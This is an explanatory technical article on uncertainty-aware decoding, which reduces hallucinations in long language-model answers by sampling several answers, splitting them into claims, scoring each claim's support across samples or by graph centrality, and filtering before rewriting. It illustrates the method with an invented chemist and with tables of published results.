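# Uncertainty-aware decoding: merging claims from several generations to reduce hallucination

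## What the method does, and the terms it needs

Uncertainty-aware decoding is a procedure for reducing the number of false statements in long answers from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) named it in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*. The procedure puts the same question to the model several times, splits the answers into single statements, measures how well the set of answers supports each statement, and writes one final answer from the statements with enough support. It relies only on the text the model produces, without a search engine, a reference work or access to the model's internals.

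### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens already written. In *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, Xiao and Wang (2021) write p(y|x) for the probability of a whole text y given an input x. They compute it by multiplying the probabilities of the text's tokens. For example, a text of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36.

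At each step, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a rule called a decoding method selects one. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Random sampling selects a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt will usually differ.

A setting called temperature controls how much the generations differ. At temperature T, the system raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, while temperature 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, which is why papers describe greedy decoding as temperature 0. For methods that compare many runs, *The Hitchhiker's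 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range. Jiang and colleagues generate one answer greedily and sample the others at temperature 1.

In this literature, a sample is one complete answer drawn at random, not one token. Each token depends on those before it, so a single unlucky draw early in a biography, such as the wrong country, can cause errors in much of what follows.

### Hallucinations, claims and how to count them

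A hallucination is a false factual claim that a model states as if it were true. Xiao and Wang, who worked on image captions and descriptions of tables, used the word for text that the input does not support. A chatbot asked for a biography usually has no source like an image or table to work from. It answers from what it learned in training, so its claims can only be checked against the facts.

Long answers usually mix true and false claims, so researchers judge each claim separately. Jiang and colleagues define a claim as the smallest semantically distinct unit of information in the output. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, give the example of a sentence about Abraham Lincoln that contains a false claim that he was born in Idaho and two true claims, one about his office and one about what he was best known for. Judging the sentence as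 a whole would mean either keeping the false claim or discarding the two true ones. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.

FActScore is also the source of the standard measure, factual precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{claims in the answer that the reference supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

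In most of these experiments, a claim counts as true if the subject's Wikipedia article supports it. Min and colleagues asked for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check every claim. In early 2023, ChatGPT's precision, the share of its claims that were supported, was 58.3%, and it fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects grew rarer. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, ran a similar test with an automatic grader on five later models and found that between 65% (GPT-4o-mini) and 79% (GPT-4o) of the claims in biographies were correct. Accuracy has improved, but such biographies would still contain a false claim every few lines.

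A model can raise its precision by saying less, as Min and colleagues point out. Jiang and colleagues give an answer of "I don't know" a perfect precision of 1, so they also report informativeness, the number of true claims in the answer, which is 0 for "I don't know". Informativeness stands in for recall, the share of all relevant facts that the answer covers, which nobody can compute without a full list of those facts. *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra, 2024) compares two answers on the causes of climate change. One names fossil fuels, deforestation and industry, and the other adds volcanic eruptions and changes in solar radiation. Both are precise, but the longer one is better. Any method that deletes doubtful claims has to be judged on both precision and informativeness, because deletion alone tends to raise precision but can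 never raise informativeness.

### Why repetition carries information

The method relies on the observation, used in *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), that facts a model has learned well tend to recur across samples, while invented details tend to vary. *SelfCheckGPT* explains this through token probabilities. Lionel Messi appears often in training text, so after "Lionel Messi is a" the token "footballer" may get a high probability and "carpenter" almost none. After "John Smith is a", the probabilities of different professions may be nearly equal. The model must still produce a profession, which it will state in the same confident tone, and it may produce a different one in the next sample.

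Direct evidence links flat probabilities to errors. Xiao and Wang sorted the verbs in machine-written image captions by how uncertain the model was at that word. Across four models, at most 3% of the verbs in the most certain group were wrong for the picture, compared with 22% to 44% in the least certain group. These were small models trained for one task, but Manakul and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-3, where token probabilities separated accurate from inaccurate sentences clearly better than chance.

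The method uses several samples instead of reading token probabilities directly, for two reasons. First, many commercial models return only text. Second, a model can express the same birthplace in a dozen wordings and spread its probability over all of them, so the probability of any one wording understates how likely the model is to assert the claim. The share of samples that contain the claim, in any wording, estimates that likelihood.

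The uncertainty estimate still describes the model rather than the world. A falsehood common in the training text can recur in every sample, and a true fact can appear only once because nothing in the other samples called for it.

### The five steps

The whole procedure, in the form that Jiang and colleagues gave it, runs as follows.

1. Sample: send the same prompt to the model several times (they use five or ten answers).
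2. Split: have a language model break answers into claims, then merge the lists so that each distinct claim appears once. The merged list is the claim pool.
3. Score: check each claim against each answer, and give it a score that reflects how well the answers support it. The simplest score is the share of answers that entail the claim, meaning that the claim follows from what the answer says.
4. Filter: drop every claim whose score falls below a chosen threshold.
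5. Write: give the surviving claims to a language model with the instruction to turn them into one coherent text.

One model can do all of these steps. In Jiang and colleagues' decoding experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo generated the samples, split them, compared them and wrote the final answer.

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Edda Lorne, a chemist invented for this example, and the model returns four samples. Splitting and merging leave a pool of four claims.

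| Claim | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: She was born in Graz | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 of 4 |
| B: She studied at the University of Zurich | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 of 4 |
| C: She won the Harcourt Medal | yes | no | no | no | 1 of 4 |
| D: She died in Trieste | no | no | no | yes | 1 of 4 |

With a threshold of one half, A and B survive, and the final answer is that Edda Lorne was born in Graz and studied at the University of Zurich. The method drops the medal and the place of death, whether or not they are true. With a threshold of one quarter, all four claims survive, and the final answer includes both C and D, which no single sample does. The threshold therefore determines how much the answer contains and how far the user should trust it.

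### From voting to merging

The method descends from self-consistency, a voting technique that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They studied problems with short answers, mostly arithmetic, and had the model write out its reasoning before stating a result. They drew 40 samples per problem instead of one greedy answer, then took the most frequent result, ignoring the reasoning. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same result more often than faulty ones do.

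*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that the correct answer can win the vote even if the model gives it only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers scatter. If the other 70% is spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each gets 7%, and the correct answer wins. But if half of all samples share the same mistake, the mistake wins, and drawing more samples makes that outcome more certain. Every later method in this family also assumes that errors scatter.

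Voting requires answers that can be counted. Two sampled biographies almost never match word for word, and *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) points out that exact matching counts equivalent answers as different when their wording differs. The inventors of self-consistency wrote that the vote requires a fixed set of possible answers, but suggested that the method could extend to open-ended text given a good measure of whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

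Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, left that judgement to the model by pasting all the samples (typically eight) into one prompt and asking it to pick the most consistent one. On TruthfulQA, an 817-question truthfulness benchmark, the share of answers that an automatic judge rated truthful rose from 62.1% under greedy decoding to 67.7% for PaLM 2-L, and from 79.8% to 82.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. More samples did not always help. Accuracy on GSM8K fell with 16 samples, which Chen and colleagues attributed to the long prompt and the model's imperfect counting.

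Choosing one whole answer has a deeper fault when the texts are long. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) observe in *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning* that long samples disagree in so many places that no single one stands out as best, and that choosing one discards whatever the others got right. In their test on biographies, universal self-consistency barely changed the precision of the smaller Llama 2 model (from 53.2% to 53.5%) and slightly lowered that of the larger one (from 63.1% to 61.6%). In the Lorne example, choosing sample 1 keeps the doubtful claim about the medal along with the two solid claims, while choosing sample 4 keeps the doubtful claim about the death and omits the university.

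SelfCheckGPT added a way to check parts of an answer against other samples. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, and annotators rated only 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate. For each passage, they drew 20 further samples at temperature 1 and compared every sentence with all of them. In one variant, a model is asked whether each sample supports the sentence, and the share of "no" answers is the sentence's hallucination score. The support score in later methods is close to one minus this score, computed for claims instead of sentences. SelfCheckGPT flags suspect sentences but leaves the text unchanged.

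In 2024 several groups moved from flagging doubtful claims to producing new text. Wang, Song and colleagues score each fact by the number of other samples that support it, then have the model write a fresh answer from the highest-scoring facts. Mohri and Hashimoto remove weakly supported claims from a single greedy answer, using a threshold that carries a statistical guarantee. Thirukovalluru and colleagues cluster sentences from 50 samples and summarise the large clusters. Jiang and colleagues present their procedure as extending this work with the full claim pool and a finer score, computed from the graph of links between claims and answers. Cheng's *Integrative Decoding* instead lets all the samples influence each next token, without listing claims.

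### Other methods with the same name

"Decoding" normally means choosing the next token. Jiang and colleagues' procedure works on finished answers and doesn't change how tokens are chosen, so the name is slightly misleading, and readers may confuse the procedure with methods that intervene at each token.

The oldest of these is the uncertainty-aware beam search of Xiao and Wang. Ordinary beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by every possible next token, and retains the most probable of the results for the next round. Xiao and Wang subtract a penalty, so that the search ranks a partial text y by

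$$\log p(y|x) - \lambda\, u(y|x)$$

where u is the uncertainty accumulated along the text and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This steers the search away from words about which the model is unsure. It makes no use of claims, and it merges nothing.

*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for yet another method. This method accounts for uncertainty about the model's parameters by combining several models. In its main version, it selects the candidate text that agrees best, on average, with the others. The result is one whole output, as in universal self-consistency.

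Even among claim-level methods, "uncertainty-aware decoding" refers to two designs. Jiang and colleagues draw the final answer from the pooled claims of several samples. Bouchard and colleagues credit them for the technique, but filter the claims of one original answer and use the other samples only to score those claims. If sample 4 were the original in the Lorne example, this second design would keep the birthplace and drop the place of death. It would also leave out the university without scoring it, although three of the four samples support it.

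## Splitting the samples into claims and removing duplicates

The final answer can contain only claims in the pool, so later steps cannot recover a fact that the samples omit or that splitting or merging loses.

### Drawing the samples

Jiang and colleagues take claims from five answers, one greedy and four sampled at temperature 1. When they use ten answers, the other five only help to score the claims. Wang and colleagues varied the number of answers that supply claims separately from the number used to check them. Their method, self-endorsement, draws ten samples at temperature 1 and no greedy answer. With the larger Llama 2 model, the biographies had a precision of 70.4% when the method used two answers in total, and 71.3% when it took facts from two answers but checked them against all ten. The small gain suggests that extra samples are of some use even if they add no claims to the pool.

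The samples have to differ, because if they were all identical, every claim would have full support and the filter couldn't distinguish reliable claims from unreliable ones. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, put 2,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, drew ten samples for each and counted the samples that repeated an earlier one. Repeats made up 30% to 50% of answers of two to four tokens and about 17% of answers of eight tokens or more. They propose using the ten candidates from beam search, which are always different texts, and weighting each by its probability. Averaged over six datasets with short answers, this improved almost every agreement-based score they tried. The advantage shrank as answers grew longer and was negligible from about seven tokens.

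A biography is far longer than that, and two samples of one rarely match in full. A support score is also a count of the very repeats that Fadeeva and colleagues consider waste. Beam search may list the likely answer once, next to nine unlikely ones, and counting all ten equally would give the unlikely ones too much weight. Correcting for this requires token probabilities, so it doesn't work with models that return only text.

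The same study compared temperatures on subsets of 500 questions, after reweighting the samples to correct for the temperature. It rated uncertainty scores on a scale from 0 (no better than chance at picking out bad answers) to 1 (perfect). On trivia questions with Gemma, the simplest agreement score reached 0.70 at temperature 0.7, 0.74 at temperature 1 and 0.68 at temperature 1.7. With Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 1.2 gave the best result, but it was barely better than temperature 1. Temperature 1 looks like a reasonable choice, though this evidence comes from short answers.

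*Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) gives some reason not to replace the greedy answer with one from beam search. It compared decoding methods that involve no randomness, and estimated uncertainty from the token probabilities of a single output. On all three models in the main test, beam search gave worse estimates on average than greedy decoding. Contrastive search, which discourages a text from repeating itself, did slightly better than greedy. The paper measured diversity by the repeated words within one output, so the result has little bearing on how much several samples differ.

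In long answers, samples repeat individual claims rather than whole texts. Bouchard and colleagues found about 25 claims per answer, and a merged list was roughly three times as long. Ten samples would thus yield about 250 claims, of which about 75 would remain after merging. Among their five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the least varied claims, but this did not noticeably harm the scores.

### Where to cut

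The cheapest way to split an answer is by sentence. Thirukovalluru and colleagues use an ordinary sentence splitter in their method, atomic self-consistency, because having a language model break down all 50 answers would be very expensive. They accept that a model would probably produce better units. Wang and colleagues point out that, apart from the problem of mixed sentences, some sentences contain no facts at all. For biographies, they ask the model for a numbered list of facts, each of them "a self-contained sentence". For arithmetic problems, they keep whole sentences.

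Jiang and colleagues also prompt a model for the "smallest possible standalone self-contained facts". The facts must be standalone because a later step compares each one with answers it did not come from. For example, "she was born there" has to become "Edda Lorne was born in Graz".

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) uses a third option, splitting answers into "factoids", which fall between sentences and claims. According to Bouchard and colleagues, each factoid holds several atomic claims.

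The example of the invented chemist Edda Lorne shows the effect of this choice. Suppose sample 1 contains the sentence "Edda Lorne was born in Graz and won the Harcourt Medal", where the birthplace is true and the medal is false. As before, all four samples give the birthplace and only sample 1 mentions the medal.

| Unit | What receives a score | Outcome with a threshold of one half |
|---|---|---|
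| Claim | The birthplace (4 of 4) and the medal (1 of 4), separately | Keeps the birthplace, drops the medal |
| Sentence, checked against each answer | The whole sentence (1 of 4) | Drops both |
| Sentence, grouped with similar sentences | A group of up to four sentences about Graz | Can keep both |
| Factoid that covers both facts | The whole factoid (1 of 4) | Drops both |

In the second and fourth rows, the birthplace may still reach the final answer through another sample that states it on its own. The third row is more worrying because atomic self-consistency groups similar sentences, counts each group's members and uses the longest sentence to represent them all. The sentence with the medal is longer than a plain statement of the birthplace, so it can become the representative, and the medal then enters the next step with the support counted for Graz. Choosing the longest sentence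 preserves detail, but the other samples may not share that detail.

Bouchard and colleagues found that the best claim-level score separated true from false better than the best sentence-level score in all ten combinations of five models and two sets of questions. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim or sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The best claim-level score reached between 0.67 and 0.80, and the best sentence-level score between 0.57 and 0.72.

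The unit also changes how accurate a model appears to be. The five models that got 65% to 79% of their claims in biographies right got only 35% to 53% of the sentences right. Most of the gap probably arises because one false detail can spoil a sentence with four true ones. (The two figures do not cover quite the same content, since the researchers removed subjective claims but kept every sentence.)

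Finer differences in splitting have a similar effect. In the sentence "Lorne was an Austrian chemist who won the Harcourt Medal", the claim about the medal is again false. One splitter may return two claims, that she was an Austrian chemist and that she won the medal, for a precision of 50%. Another may separate "Austrian" from "chemist", which makes three claims and a precision of 67%. Precision figures are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same splitter. Bouchard and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all splitting, merging and grading, and they caution that a different model could change both the absolute results and the ranking of the methods.

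Some checks can work better with units larger than single claims. Instead of comparing a claim with whole answers, one can turn it into a question, ask the model several times and see whether the replies agree. Bouchard and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct replies, since she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so disagreement among the replies doesn't indicate an error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the expected answer. The full sentence lists all five professions, so it allows a question with one complete answer. On biographies, questions made from sentences did better than questions made from claims for all five models. Farquhar and colleagues had obtained better results with their factoids. Uncertainty-aware decoding compares claims directly with answers,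 so it avoids this problem.

### Removing duplicates

Jiang and colleagues merge the lists of claims one after another. They start with the claims of the first answer. A language model then receives this list together with the claims of the second answer, and returns those new claims that no claim in the first list already entails. These join the list, and the process repeats with the next answer. If C with subscript i stands for the claims of answer i, P for the growing pool and M for the merge, then

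$$P_1 = C_1, \qquad P_i = M(P_{i-1},\, C_i) \quad \text{for } i = 2, \dots, N$$

Five answers require four merges, and P₅ is the finished pool. Each unit being merged must hold only one fact. Bouchard and colleagues merge only claims because two sentences often share some facts but not others, which leaves their union undefined.

The two possible mistakes in merging have different consequences. If the model misses a paraphrase, the pool contains the same fact twice, both versions get about the same score, and the final text may be slightly repetitive. If it wrongly treats a new claim as already covered, that claim is left out of the pool.

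Entailment also works in only one direction, so the order of the answers can matter. Suppose sample 1 gives Lorne's birth date as 4 March 1901 and the other three give only the year. If one of those three comes first, "born in 1901" enters the pool, and the full date joins it later because the year doesn't entail the full date. All four samples support the year and only one supports the full date, so the filter keeps the year. If sample 1 comes first, the merge discards "born in 1901" because the full date already entails it. The pool then contains only the full date, which falls below the threshold with support from one sample in four. The final answer therefore gives no year of birth, although all four samples agree on it.

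In their notation, Jiang and colleagues list the greedy answer first, but they did not test whether another order changes the result. Discarding a claim only if it and an existing claim entail each other would prevent this loss, but it would leave a larger pool with more overlapping claims.

Thirukovalluru and colleagues avoid the extra language model calls by grouping sentences by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm starts with each sentence in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups until none are close enough to merge. For questions whose answer is a list of names, they compare spelling instead and group names that differ by only a few letters.

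One of their experiments tested this grouping on QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have many correct answers, such as names of people or works. The full method, which keeps the largest groups, had a precision of 23.0%. Picking the same number of groups at random gave 11.9%, while skipping the grouping and picking items at random from all 50 answers gave 22.2%. A likely explanation is that a random draw from the raw answers still favours names that recur, whereas a random draw from the groups gives a name that appears once the same chance as a name that appears 40 times. Removing duplicates therefore loses useful information unless the method records how many there were.

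On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need longer answers, random groups did better than random sentences and nearly as well as the full method. Thirukovalluru and colleagues attribute this to fewer hallucinations in those answers. Variety helps more than strict filtering when most of the material is true.

Wang and colleagues remove duplicates last, after discarding the weakly supported facts. They use K-means, which sorts items into a fixed number of groups, and set that number to the average number of facts per sample. They represent each fact by its word counts, ignoring word order, and include the fact nearest the centre of each group in the final answer. The approach is simple and fast, but word counts are a crude guide to meaning. "Lorne was born in Graz" and "Graz was her birthplace" share few words, so they may end up in separate groups and the answer may repeat the fact. "Lorne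 studied in Zurich" and "Lorne taught in Zurich" differ in only one word, so they may end up in the same group, in which case one of two distinct facts is lost. Filtering first limits the harm, since every fact lost or repeated at this point has already passed the threshold.

### Contradictions and missing context

Similar wording causes the most trouble when it hides a contradiction. "Lorne was born in 1901" and "Lorne was born in 1910" differ only in the order of the last two digits. The merge used by Jiang and colleagues should keep both claims, because neither entails the other, and support is then counted separately for each date. Grouping by embeddings may put them together. The group's size would then combine the votes for both dates, and the longest sentence would represent the group, regardless of which date it gives.

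Keeping both dates is the right choice at this stage, but the merge does not record that they conflict. A threshold above one half will still keep at most one of them, provided no answer contradicts itself. Each answer then supports at most one of the dates, so their support scores add up to at most 1. A lower threshold can keep both. For example, if three of five answers give 1901 and two give 1910, a threshold of 0.4 keeps both dates.

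Pronouns are a problem mainly for methods that split by sentence. The summarising prompt of Thirukovalluru and colleagues includes a worked example about who played a character named Nathan in a television series. The sentences gathered from the samples name two actors. They also include "He did an amazing job" and a remark that he was much younger than his predecessors, neither of which identifies the actor. The example's solution links the remark about age to the actor who took over in 1994, which may be correct, but the sentence alone doesn't establish it. Counting how many samples contain the same sentence doesn't help, because ten samples could include "he was younger" while referring to different people.

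Prompting for self-contained claims resolves most pronouns, but some claims still depend on others. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes claims can be separated and taken out of context, which may not always be possible. For example, one of four samples might include the claim that Lorne won the Harcourt Medal in 1934, another that she won a different prize that year, and the other two nothing about an award. Each specific claim has support of 1 of 4, while "Lorne won an award in 1934" has 2 of 4. With a threshold of one half, the final answer reports an award without naming it. If both awards were invented, the vaguer claim is also false, yet it has more support than either specific one.

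## Scoring each claim by how many samples support it

The finished claim pool contains both true and false claims, so the filter ranks them by a score. The simplest score is the share of samples that support a claim. Several others exist, and some also use the links between claims.

### The support score

For a claim c and N samples, r₁ to r with subscript N, Jiang and colleagues write the support score as

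$$\mathrm{SC}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,r_i \Rightarrow c\,]$$

The double arrow means "entails". Each term in the sum is 1 if the sample entails the claim and 0 if it doesn't, so the score is the fraction of the N samples that support the claim. In the Edda Lorne example, the birthplace (A) scores 1, the university (B) 0.75, and the medal (C) and the place of death (D) 0.25 each.

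One of these votes is almost guaranteed, because the answer that supplied a claim will nearly always entail it. Wang and colleagues therefore leave that answer out and divide by N − 1. Their endorsement score is 3 of 3 for A, 2 of 3 for B, and 0 of 3 for C and D. As long as the source answer does entail its own claim, the endorsement score g follows directly from the support score:

$$g(c) = \frac{N \cdot \mathrm{SC}(c) - 1}{N - 1}$$

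For a given number of samples, the two scores rank the claims in the same order, but the same threshold can keep different claims. A claim that two of four samples support has a support score of 0.5 and an endorsement score of 0.33. Bouchard and colleagues also leave a claim's source out of the count, since they compare the claims in one original answer with ten other samples.

### Judging whether a sample entails a claim

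Jiang and colleagues have the language model judge whether a sample supports a claim. They give it the sample as context, followed by the claim, and ask for a yes or no answer. Wang and colleagues tell the model to treat the other sample as true and label the claim true, false or inconclusive. Both tasks are reading comprehension, so the model can recognize that a text gives Graz as Lorne's birthplace without having learned where she was born.

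Wang and colleagues found that endorsement scores rose with accuracy for both of their Llama 2 models, but the relationship was weaker for the smaller one, which gave high scores to some false facts. They also tried showing the judge only the facts from each sample that shared the most keywords with the claim. With five facts per sample, the precision of the final biographies stayed within one point of the result for full samples. With a single fact, it fell from 67.7% to 62.5% for the smaller model, but only from 73.1% to 72.4% for the larger one.

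Bouchard and colleagues instead use a small classifier trained for natural language inference. For each sample, it returns the probabilities that the sample entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. The support score is the average entailment probability across samples. If four samples give 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.05, the score is 0.625. A judge that answered yes above 0.5 would count three of the four samples as support, for a score of 0.75.

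The three probabilities can also be used to compute other scores, which differ mainly in how they count samples that don't mention the claim. Suppose a sample doesn't mention the Harcourt Medal, and the classifier returns 0.02 for entailment, 0.03 for contradiction and 0.95 for neither. The entailment score is 0.02, which counts the omission against the claim. The non-contradiction score is 1 minus the probability of contradiction, or 0.97, which treats the same omission as agreement. A third score divides entailment by the sum of entailment and contradiction. This gives 0.4 here, but the result means little because both probabilities are tiny.

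Plain entailment separated true claims from false ones best in all ten combinations of model and question set that Bouchard and colleagues tested. For biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.77 for the ratio and 0.72 for non-contradiction. A sample's omission of a claim is therefore useful evidence against it, at least on average, because a model that has learned a fact about someone tends to mention it.

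### The graph of samples and claims

Support scores each claim separately, but Jiang and colleagues also consider which other claims appear in the same samples. They draw a graph with one node for each sample and one for each claim, and connect a sample to a claim if the sample entails it. The number of connections a claim has is its degree, which is the support score before division by N. Network researchers have many other measures of how central a node is, and any of them can serve as a score.

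The most successful in Jiang and colleagues' tests was closeness centrality. The distance between two nodes is the smallest number of lines one has to follow to get from one to the other. In a connected graph, closeness is the number of other nodes divided by the sum of the distances to them:

$$C(v) = \frac{|V| - 1}{\sum_{u} d(v,u)}$$

Here |V| is the number of nodes and d(v,u) is the distance between v and u. The Lorne graph has eight nodes (four samples and four claims), so the numerator is 7.

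| Claim | Distance to samples 1, 2, 3, 4 | Distance to the other claims | Sum | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: born in Graz | 1, 1, 1, 1 | B 2, C 2, D 2 | 10 | 0.70 |
| B: studied in Zurich | 1, 1, 1, 3 | A 2, C 2, D 4 | 14 | 0.50 |
| C: won the medal | 1, 3, 3, 3 | A 2, B 2, D 4 | 18 | 0.39 |
| D: died in Trieste | 3, 3, 3, 1 | A 2, B 4, C 4 | 20 | 0.35 |

C and D each appear in only one sample, but C has higher closeness because its sample also contains B. The path from D to B has to go through sample 4, claim A and one of the first three samples. The idea is that an answer that gets the well-supported facts right is more trustworthy on its other facts.

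If at least one claim has full support, as A does here, every distance is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the sum has a simple form. Let M be the number of claims, k the number of samples that entail the claim, and m the number of other claims that share at least one sample with it. Then

$$\sum_{u} d(v,u) = 3N + 4(M-1) - 2(k+m)$$

For a given question, closeness centrality ranks claims by k + m, where k is the number of samples that support a claim and m is the number of other claims that appear alongside it in those samples. With five samples, k is at most 5, while m can reach 20 or more in a pool of realistic size. Much of the ranking then depends on m, whether or not those other claims are true.

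Closeness can rank a claim from a longer answer above one with more support. Suppose sample 1 also contains three invented details that no other sample mentions, and samples 2 and 3 both say that Lorne taught in Basel. The medal's only supporter is sample 1, which now contains five other claims, so k + m is 6. The post in Basel has two supporters, but the only other claims they contain are A and B, so k + m is 4. The medal scores 0.39 and the post in Basel scores 0.34.

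In practice, the claims that appear alongside a claim do seem to help predict whether it is true. Jiang and colleagues measured the distances between pairs of claims in biographies by GPT-3.5 and found that false claims were generally farther from other claims than true ones were. Some of that difference reflects support alone, since a claim supported by more samples is closer to all the others.

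The formula needs a correction when the graph falls into separate parts. Imagine a fifth sample about a different Edda Lorne that contains only the claim that she was a painter. This claim is one step from its sample and can't reach anything else, so within its own part it has a perfect closeness of 1. The correction multiplies each score by the share of other nodes that the claim can reach. The painter claim reaches 1 of 9 and drops to 0.11, while A reaches 7 of 9 and gets 0.54. (The correction as printed in the paper would raise the scores of isolated claims, but the researchers computed them with networkx, a standard software library that lowers them.)

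Other centrality measures did less well. Betweenness counts how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. A claim found in only one sample lies on no such path, so its betweenness is always 0, and C and D stay tied. Betweenness did worse than plain support in all twelve of Jiang and colleagues' main tests. PageRank scores a node by how often a random walk along the lines would visit it. It did better than support in some tests and worse in others. Bouchard and colleagues added two more measures. Harmonic centrality adds up the inverses of a node's distances to the others, so an unreachable node contributes nothing. Laplacian centrality measures how much a quantity computed from the whole graph drops when the claim is removed.

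In *SeSE*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of graph for the claims in a greedy answer. Their algorithm sorts the nodes into the nested groups that give the shortest description of a random walk on the graph. A claim is more uncertain the harder it is for the walk to reach it through these groups, so claims in the densely connected core are scored as the most certain. They report better results than existing methods across 24 combinations of model and dataset, but only four involve long answers.

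### Asking the model how sure it is

A simpler option is to ask the model for its confidence. Jiang and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In one, the model rates each claim after the answer is split, on a six-step scale from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". In the other, it gives each claim a confidence number while splitting the answer, which takes almost no extra computation. For GPT-3.5's biographies, the separate rating had an AUROC of 0.748 and the rating during splitting had 0.537, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.835 for the support score based on five samples.

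P(True) is a related method in which the model answers whether a claim is true or false, and the score is the probability of "true". Since these probabilities aren't available for many commercial models, Jiang and colleagues asked ten times and used the share of "true" answers. On the same biography task, P(True) scored 0.756 for GPT-4, 0.609 for GPT-3.5 and 0.580 for Llama 3, while support scored above 0.8 for all three.

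Both methods require the model to identify its own mistakes, whereas support requires it only to compare texts. Stated confidence can still help when combined with support. When Jiang and colleagues averaged the separate rating with the support score, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 rose from 0.835 to 0.870. But on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the separate rating did worse than chance for GPT-4 (0.452), and including it reduced the AUROC from 0.731 to 0.596.

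### Turning claims into questions

A third family consists of the question-based checks mentioned earlier, which take a claim out of its original context and score it by how well repeated replies to a question about it agree. The best-known version is the long-form semantic entropy of Farquhar and colleagues. It groups replies with the same meaning and computes

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j$$

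where p with subscript j is the share of replies in group j. If all replies mean the same, the entropy is 0. If five replies to "Where was Edda Lorne born?" include four for Graz and one for Vienna, it is 0.50 (with natural logarithms), and if all five differ, it is 1.61. Higher entropy means a less certain claim.

The score misleads when a question has several right answers, as with Katherine Ryan's many professions. If Lorne studied in both Zurich and Vienna, an accurate model may name each city in half its replies. The entropy is then 0.69, the same as if the model gave one right answer half the time and one wrong answer the other half.

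Another weakness of Bouchard and colleagues' version of the score is that its formula compares the replies with each other but never with the claim. If the original answer has Lorne dying in Trieste and every reply gives Venice, the replies agree perfectly, so the claim about Trieste gets the highest score. In their tests, the best question-based score reached an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.65 on claims in biographies, and 0.56 to 0.59 on their other set of questions. Stated confidence did better for all five models on the second set, but its results on biographies were mixed.

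*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) avoids the second weakness by asking the model how far the replies contradict the claim and the claims before it, then combining the result with the support score. Across six models, the combination reached an average AUROC of 0.864 on biographies, compared with 0.833 for support alone. On LongFact, a set of prompts on many subjects, it reached 0.740, compared with 0.723. A contradicted claim also lowers the scores of the claims that follow it, on the grounds that a model that has made one thing up tends to continue the story. This raised the average on biographies only slightly, from 0.849 to 0.856 across four models. Questioning the model seems to work better as a supplement to the support score than as a replacement for it.

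### Two comparisons with different results

Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on 100 people from FActScore and 100 subjects from PopQA. PopQA's questions cover less well-known entities, and the researchers adapted them for long answers. The tests covered more than 2,000 claims each on average, all from merged pools. The tested model also judged entailment by answering yes or no. GPT-4-Turbo then labelled each claim true, false or subjective using Wikipedia, and the researchers dropped the subjective ones.

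| Questions | Model | Support, 5 samples | Closeness, 5 samples | Support, 10 samples | Closeness, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | GPT-3.5 | 0.835 | 0.892 | 0.852 | 0.898 |
| FActScore | GPT-4 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.839 | 0.855 |
| FActScore | Llama 3 70B | 0.801 | 0.857 | 0.829 | 0.867 |
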